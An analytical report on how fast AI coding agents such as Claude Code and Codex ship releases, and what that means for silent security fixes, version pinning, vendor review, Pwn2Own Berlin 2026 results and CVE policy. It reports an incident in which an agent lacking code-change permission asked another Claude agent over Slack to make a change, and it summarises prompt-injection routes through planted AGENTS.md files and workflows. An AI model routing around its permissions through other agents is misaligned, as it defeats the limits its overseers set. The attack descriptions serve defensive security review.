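Claude Code received about 30 updates in May 2026, more than one per working day. Few companies could review a tool at that pace. Most either install each version as it arrives or delay updating and stay exposed to flaws the vendor has already fixed. Vendors review their own code before release but publish little that would let outsiders judge how well they do it.

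### How often new versions appear

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the releases of five open-source harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 releases a week, Codex 12.4 and Gemini CLI 10.3. Over the same period, the editor Visual Studio Code averaged 0.8 and GitHub's command-line tool 0.6.

The harness release counts evidently include test builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases in the study, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues found only 43 stable versions to test. A single version can add many test builds to the count. By mid-July 2026, Codex 0.145.0 was on its 16th alpha build and still had no stable release, according to Vaughan's *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary*.

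*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) counted only stable releases, up to late August 2026. It also included Claude Code, which the earlier study left out because its source code isn't public. The last column shows the paper's totals divided by the approximate number of weeks since each tool's first release.

| Tool | Releases a week, March 2025 to February 2026 | Stable releases to August 2026 | Stable releases a week |
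|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 | 930 | about 15 |
| Codex | 12.4 | 175 | about 2.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 | 192 | about 3 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 | 120 | about 2 |
| Claude Code | Not counted | 494 | about 6 |

The two studies cover different periods, so test builds may not explain the whole difference. Even so, someone who installs only stable versions of Codex gets about three times as many releases as a Visual Studio Code user, well below the 15 times implied by the first column.

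Frequent releases leave less time to notice a mistake after a change is approved. An approved change to Visual Studio Code usually waits days for the next release, while a change to a harness may reach users the same day. Frequent releases don't mean more commits. Visual Studio Code's developers made 47.9 commits a day, more than the developers of any of the five harnesses, but put about 421 into each release, compared with about seven for Codex. Harness developers don't approve changes unusually fast either. The median review took three to four hours for Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, and less than an hour for Visual Studio Code.

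### What changes between versions

An update to a coding agent can change the text sent to the model as well as the agent's code. Paixão and colleagues ran each stable release in a fresh container and recorded the standing instructions and tool descriptions in its first request to the model. Of the 1,867 updates they could compare, 544 (29%) changed the instructions or tool descriptions.

Most of these changes were small, but a few were large. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool descriptions with one tool for finding the others, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next version restored the descriptions a day later. Qwen Code 0.21.2 added about 65,000 characters of tool descriptions in one update.

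These texts matter for security because some of them cover permissions and actions that are hard to reverse. Paixão and colleagues linked changes in the four open-source harnesses to the developers' own explanations. Developers cited safety or security for only 13 of the 444 changes they explained. Of those changes, 24 affected the instructions on permissions and risky actions. Developers cited safety for two of the 24 and a wish to correct or steer the model's behaviour for 13. They may have had safety in mind without writing it down, but a reviewer who searched the records for the word "security" would miss most of the edits to those instructions.

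Ordinary software tests can miss changes in how an agent behaves. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive versions of Qwen Code with the same model on the same 50 programming tasks. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and solved the same share of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. It had passed all the project's automated checks, but none of Qwen Code's more than 300 tests measured how the agent performed on realistic tasks. The study didn't look at security, but a release that made the model more willing to follow planted instructions could pass the same kind of tests.

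### Fixes that arrive without an advisory

When a vendor publishes a fix, it also tells attackers what was wrong. The flaw becomes an N-day, which still affects every copy that hasn't been updated.

*Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk* (Pik, 2026) reviews the notes for every Claude Code release from April to early June 2026 and identifies more than 30 security-relevant fixes, eleven of them in version 2.1.98. *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt* (Rapoport, 2026) identifies twelve such fixes in Codex's 14 stable releases over seven weeks. Pik and Rapoport both work for Backslash Security, which sells a product that lists the Claude Code versions on a company's machines, so it benefits if companies worry about old versions. But anyone can check the fixes in the vendors' release notes and, for Codex, in the public code.

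Several of the flaws left a protection apparently in place when it wasn't working:

- Before Claude Code 2.1.154, one malformed entry in a company's policy on MCP servers made Claude Code discard the whole policy without a warning.
- Before 2.1.162, a rule against reading a file didn't cover Claude Code's search tools, which could still return the file's contents.
- Before Codex 0.141.0, a hook could report that it had blocked a tool's result while a running script still received it.

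An administrator who checked the settings would have found nothing wrong with them.

Backslash's own label, "security-relevant", covers more than clear vulnerabilities. For example, one of the twelve Codex entries reworks the encrypted storage of credentials, although Codex could already encrypt them. Rapoport reproduced only one of the flaws from start to finish, by sending the same request to the versions just before and after the fix. Neither author knew of any attack that had used these flaws.

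None of the twelve Codex fixes came with a CVE, even though OpenAI had opened an internal security ticket for at least one of them. Pik overstates the problem in writing that a line in the release notes is the only notice Claude Code users get, since Anthropic has published CVEs for other flaws. But Anthropic has also announced some fixes even less clearly.

| Public notice of the fix | Example in Claude Code | Who is likely to notice |
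|---|---|---|
| A CVE | 2.1.163, which stopped leaks through public download counters | Anyone with a scanner for known flaws |
| A line in the release notes | 2.1.154, which stopped one bad entry from cancelling a policy | Anyone who reads the notes for each version |
| Neither | 2.1.179, which fixed Plugin4Shell | People who followed the researchers' own disclosure |

Claude Code's standard installer updates the program automatically. Copies installed through package managers such as Homebrew usually need a manual update, as does Codex. An agent session that stays open keeps the version it started with, and a build system keeps whatever version its image contains. Some careful users are therefore among the most exposed to N-days, such as companies that pin a version, meaning they approve one and require everyone to use it.

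### Waiting or updating at once

Developers typically wait a week or more before installing a new version because updates often bring short-term problems, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026). If a vendor releases r versions a day and a team waits w days before installing each one, the team is always

r × w

versions behind. At 30 releases a month, r is about 1, so a team that waits 14 days runs about 14 versions behind. May wasn't an exceptional month, either. Claude Code was at version 2.1.162 on 3 June, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) used 2.1.322 as its baseline on 12 November. That is 160 version numbers in 162 days, although Anthropic may have skipped some.

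The same calculation works for security fixes. Thirty fixes in about nine weeks is 3.3 a week, so a team with a 14-day delay would be missing about seven at any time. Many companies update at intervals, which puts them further behind. If a team moves once a month to a version that is already two weeks old, its version would be 29 days old on average and 44 days old just before the next move, so it would be missing about 14 fixes on average and 21 at worst. Not all of those fixes would matter to every team, and they tend to arrive in clusters.

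A team that updates immediately gets every fix but runs code it hasn't examined. Reviewing each version for two hours would take 60 hours a month, and for Claude Code the team could only read the release notes and test the program, since the source isn't public. New versions can also introduce problems. Claude Code 2.1.193 reintroduced a dangerous Git call, and Amazon Q 1.84.0 shipped with an attacker's code.

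Willison (2026) recommends waiting a few days before installing new versions of software packages, in the hope that somebody else will spot a malicious one. The advice is sound for packages in general, where attackers often publish harmful versions, but it works only if somebody examines the new version during those days. Waiting to update a coding agent also delays its security fixes.

A team could avoid most of this conflict by installing urgent fixes immediately and waiting a few days to install ordinary updates, but only if it knows which updates contain urgent fixes. It can't tell when vendors fix vulnerabilities silently, which is a stronger objection to silent fixes than the absence of a CVE. Until vendors label security fixes consistently, someone at the company has to read the notes for each version and decide how soon to install it.

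Pik recommends setting a minimum version for the whole company and raising it after each important fix. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code won't start if its version is outside the range an administrator allows. Vaughan explains that Codex's company policy file can't enforce a minimum version directly, because Codex must already be running to read it. A company would need a check in its build system or in the software that manages its laptops.

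Delaying an update seems to have little effect on performance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 difficult tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code, version 1.0.100. The model solved 34, within one task of its result with a current release, and only the cost differed noticeably. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no significant improvement in the share of tasks solved over 35 versions of Qwen Code. But version 1.0.100 would be a poor choice for real work, because it still lets a project run code before the user has trusted it (CVE-2025-59536), and performance tests wouldn't reveal that the fix is missing.

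### How quickly test results age

Fast releases also limit how long a security test stays useful. By the time Anthropic published the July 2026 comparison of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review. A company choosing between the products in September could use the comparison to see how the July versions had performed, but not how the current versions would.

Freezing the coding agent's version makes an experiment fairer, but the version can be out of date before the experiment ends. Davidovich and colleagues tested their Claude models with Claude Code 2.1.206. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which that version didn't recognise, so they had to test the new model with 2.1.220. *What Does a Harness Buy?* ran Opus 5 in a much older release, so the problem may depend on the setup. By mid-November, Claude Code's version number had risen by another 102.

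An old test result may still be correct. Paixão and colleagues found that 71% of the updates they compared left the built-in instructions and tools unchanged, so many versions in a row may behave in much the same way. But readers can't tell which update changed the behavior. Paixão's and Ben Sghaier's teams both ask researchers to report the exact version of the harness they used. That lets readers see how old a result is, but somebody still has to repeat the test on the new version to find out whether the result holds.

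### Features that arrive switched on

New features can widen the attack surface even if they have no flaws. On 8 June 2026, Anthropic switched on dynamic workflows in Claude Code for all customers, according to PromptArmor's *What is the risk of Claude Dynamic Workflows?*. In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a script that runs in the background and directs up to 1,000 subagents, each of which can read and edit files and run commands. The feature suits jobs such as searching a large codebase for bugs.

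In auto mode, Claude Code prompts the user for consent before their first workflow, and later workflows start in any project without a prompt. Approving one workflow in a familiar project therefore works like a broad allow rule, because it also covers later workflows in unfamiliar projects. A setting called ultracode, which lets Claude decide when a workflow is worthwhile, skips even the first prompt.

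PromptArmor also found that Anthropic's documentation was wrong about the subagents' permissions. According to the documentation, subagents ran in a fixed mode that let them edit project files but run only a limited set of commands. In practice, they inherited the main session's mode, even when that mode bypassed all checks. An administrator who relied on the documentation would have approved subagents with fewer restrictions than intended.

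PromptArmor, which sells a service that alerts companies to changes like this one, doesn't report a successful attack through a workflow. It argues that an injected instruction could make Claude write a malicious workflow, and that the classifiers checking the subagents would have too little information about where the instruction came from. This is plausible but untested. In the version that Paixão and colleagues examined, the workflow tool's description included an instruction to start a workflow only when the user explicitly asked for several agents. This makes accidents less likely, but a hijacked model can ignore it.

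Other defaults changed in the following months. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* records that auto mode became the starting mode and that Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in projects without its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md. Instructions planted in AGENTS.md could therefore reach Claude Code in projects where it hadn't loaded that file before. None of these changes is a vulnerability, and each has a reasonable purpose. But a company that approved Claude Code in May after a careful review was using a substantially different product by November.

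Administrators can switch off dynamic workflows for everyone or for particular roles, but only if they know the feature exists. A vendor could instead leave new features off in managed organisations until an administrator accepts them, though this would slow adoption.

### How vendors review their own code

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of its internal review. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, says that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Clinton says human reviewers had become a bottleneck, so the company gave much of the review work to AI.

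Several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, now check every pull request alongside conventional scanning tools. Anthropic divides its code by risk. People must approve every change to some parts, while AI can approve changes to others, and people then check a sample of its approvals. New AI reviewers start with a trial period in which a person confirms their comments, and staff test them by submitting malicious changes to see whether they catch them. Anthropic also hires outside testers for major launches and pays members of the public who report flaws.

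Clinton gives two figures in support. The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The first figure measures how often reviewers leave substantive comments rather than how many flaws they catch, although Anthropic does require its AI reviewers to prove their findings. The second is more useful, but it is based on known bugs in a different product, and it means the checks would have missed about two-thirds of them. Clinton doesn't say which risk level Claude Code falls under, so outsiders can't tell whether a person approves each change to its permission checks.

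Separate agents may share blind spots if they run on the same model, although Clinton argues that they don't. They have different tasks and information, but if Claude misunderstands how a command works when it writes a check, another copy may misunderstand it in the same way when it reviews the check. The conventional scanners and the human sample reduce this risk.

Clinton describes an incident at Anthropic involving an agent that investigates outages and had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over Slack to make a change for it, and a human reviewer stopped the change. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, and it arose because the new model behaved in a way the designers hadn't expected. Anthropic, which built both agents, concluded that an agent's limits must account for the other agents it can reach.

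AI review can find serious flaws. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the company's AI reviewer found critical vulnerabilities in widely used programs such as OpenSSH and Chromium, and that 14 of its findings received CVEs. People had examined these mature projects for years. If AI can find flaws they missed, it can probably also help vendors check their own harnesses faster than human reviewers could. But the announcement doesn't show how many flaws the tool missed, and attackers can use similar tools to study each new release.

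Outside researchers do much of the remaining work. They found most of the CVE-listed flaws described in earlier sections, usually after release. Vendors also commission tests, such as Apollo Research's two weeks of attacks on auto mode. These tests go deeper than an ordinary bug report, but each covers only one version and usually one feature.

### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers attack widely used products in public, and the vendors receive the details of the flaws. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative added a category for coding agents to the May 2026 contest. According to *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), a qualifying attack had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or repository, and cross a security boundary in ordinary use. The rules excluded attacks that needed a mode without permission checks. They also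 excluded misleading displays, unless these affected a permission prompt.

The contest counts an entry as a "collision" if the attack works but uses a flaw that someone had already reported. On the first day, Compass Security broke into Codex with a single new flaw, while two other entries, against Codex and Claude Code, used flaws that the vendors already knew about, as Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. Childs's second report adds two successful attacks on Cursor and one on Codex, and Childs's third another on Codex and two collisions on Claude Code. Together, the three days produced these results:

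| Target | Attempts | New flaws | Known flaws | Failed | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $10,000 |

Ten of the eleven attempts worked, but contestants prepare in advance and enter only when they expect to succeed, so that proportion doesn't measure how easy these products are to attack in general. The results don't rank the products either. Four attempts on Anthropic's products produced no new flaw, which may mean that many researchers had already searched them. However, one of those entries was a collision only because an earlier contestant had used the same flaw.

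The first day's attack on Claude Code worked on stage even though it was a collision, meaning that Anthropic already knew about the flaw. So a company that releases a new version almost every day can still take longer than a day to fix a particular problem. Childs doesn't say how long Anthropic had known.

Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the weaknesses in all three coding agents to similar causes. The agents rely on older developer tools whose powerful features have become liabilities, and they ask users to accept risks that users may be unable to judge. Git's ability to run commands from a project's settings is an example of the first cause, and the trust dialog is an example of the second. Neither cause would disappear if vendors released less often. Trend Micro also sells security products, but its account matches the independent findings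 of Check Point, Datadog and others.

The contest received more entries than it could accept, so a lack of capacity also limits external review. The contest also takes place on fixed dates, and the products it tested in May had changed many times by autumn.

### What a vendor counts as a flaw

An outside report leads to a CVE only if someone with the authority to issue one accepts that the product has a vulnerability. That is often the vendor, so the outcome depends heavily on how the vendor defines its product's security boundary. A vendor that sets the boundary at the user's decision to trust a project will treat code that runs before that decision as a vulnerability and code that runs afterwards as a feature. Of Check Point's three findings in Claude Code, CVEs were issued only for the two in which a project took effect before the user had decided whether to trust it.

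The same reasoning explains why Anthropic didn't treat Rehberger's attack on auto mode as a vulnerability and why OpenAI issued no CVE for Novee's finding. Cursor at first rejected the DuneSlide report on similar grounds.

Vendors need a line of this kind. If every successful prompt injection received a CVE, the CVE list would fill with problems that no update can remove, and companies would start to ignore it. Pwn2Own's organisers, who don't sell a coding agent, drew a similar line in the contest's rules.

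The practice causes problems when a vendor decides that something isn't a vulnerability but changes the product anyway. The old behaviour was evidently worth removing, yet companies on older versions aren't told about it. OpenAI's internal ticket for one of the Codex fixes suggests that its staff sometimes recognise a security problem without announcing it as one. A vendor could keep its strict definition of a vulnerability and still mark such changes in the release notes as affecting security. This would take little work and give companies the information they need to decide whether an update can wait.

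The number of published fixes is a poor measure of a product's security. Pik points out that Claude Code's release notes are more detailed than its competitors', so its fixes are easier to count. A vendor that publishes less will look safer in a comparison of release notes.

### Does speed itself make the tools less secure?

There is a good argument that frequent releases make users safer, because a finished fix has to wait for the next release. At 0.8 releases a week, Visual Studio Code ships about once every nine days, so a fix finished at a random time would wait more than four days on average. At one release a day, it would wait half a day on average. With automatic updates, most users would have it soon afterwards. Small releases also make it easier to find and undo the change that caused a problem.

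The advantage is smaller than those averages suggest, because vendors with slow schedules can release an urgent fix early. The advantage also depends on automatic updates, which Codex didn't have when Rapoport reviewed it in June. Automatic updates can also deliver an attacker's code if the attacker gets it into a release.

Frequent releases can inconvenience attackers too. Trend Micro notes that a contestant may spend weeks on an attack against Ollama, a frequently updated program for running models on one's own computer, and then find that it fails on the latest version. The same should apply to coding agents. A company that has pinned an old version gets no protection from this, because the attack still works on that version.

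Haste does seem to have played a part in some cases. Anthropic repaired Claude Code's guard against catastrophic deletions twice in two months, and Novee's researcher found new routes after each patch. But slower projects also need repeated repairs, and Visual Studio Code once had trust flaws much like those in today's harnesses. These cases show that permission checks are difficult to get right, and such failures would be nearly as likely on a slow release schedule as on a fast one.

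No study cited here shows that releasing faster causes more security flaws. The closest evidence is a test by Ben Sghaier and colleagues of whether the quality of a Qwen Code release was related to the number of days since the previous one. The number of days was not significantly correlated with the share of tasks solved (ρ = 0.23, p = 0.18), the tokens used (ρ = −0.04, p = 0.84) or the number of tool calls (ρ = −0.16, p = 0.37). The correlation, ρ, ranges from −1 to 1, and p is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

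This result doesn't rule out harm from fast releases. It covers 35 versions of one harness, too few to detect a modest effect, and Qwen Code never had a period of slow releases for comparison. Above all, the study didn't count security flaws. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite earlier research on Firefox and Chrome, which found that faster releases can bring improvements to users sooner but may lower quality. Those browsers released far less often than today's harnesses, so the finding may not apply to them.

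Backslash's counts also don't show whether fast releases leave enough time for security review, because they record when vendors fixed flaws, not when vendors introduced them. Thirty fixes in nine weeks could mean that Anthropic was adding flaws quickly or working through old ones. Fast releases do, however, give people outside the company less time to examine each version before the next one replaces it.
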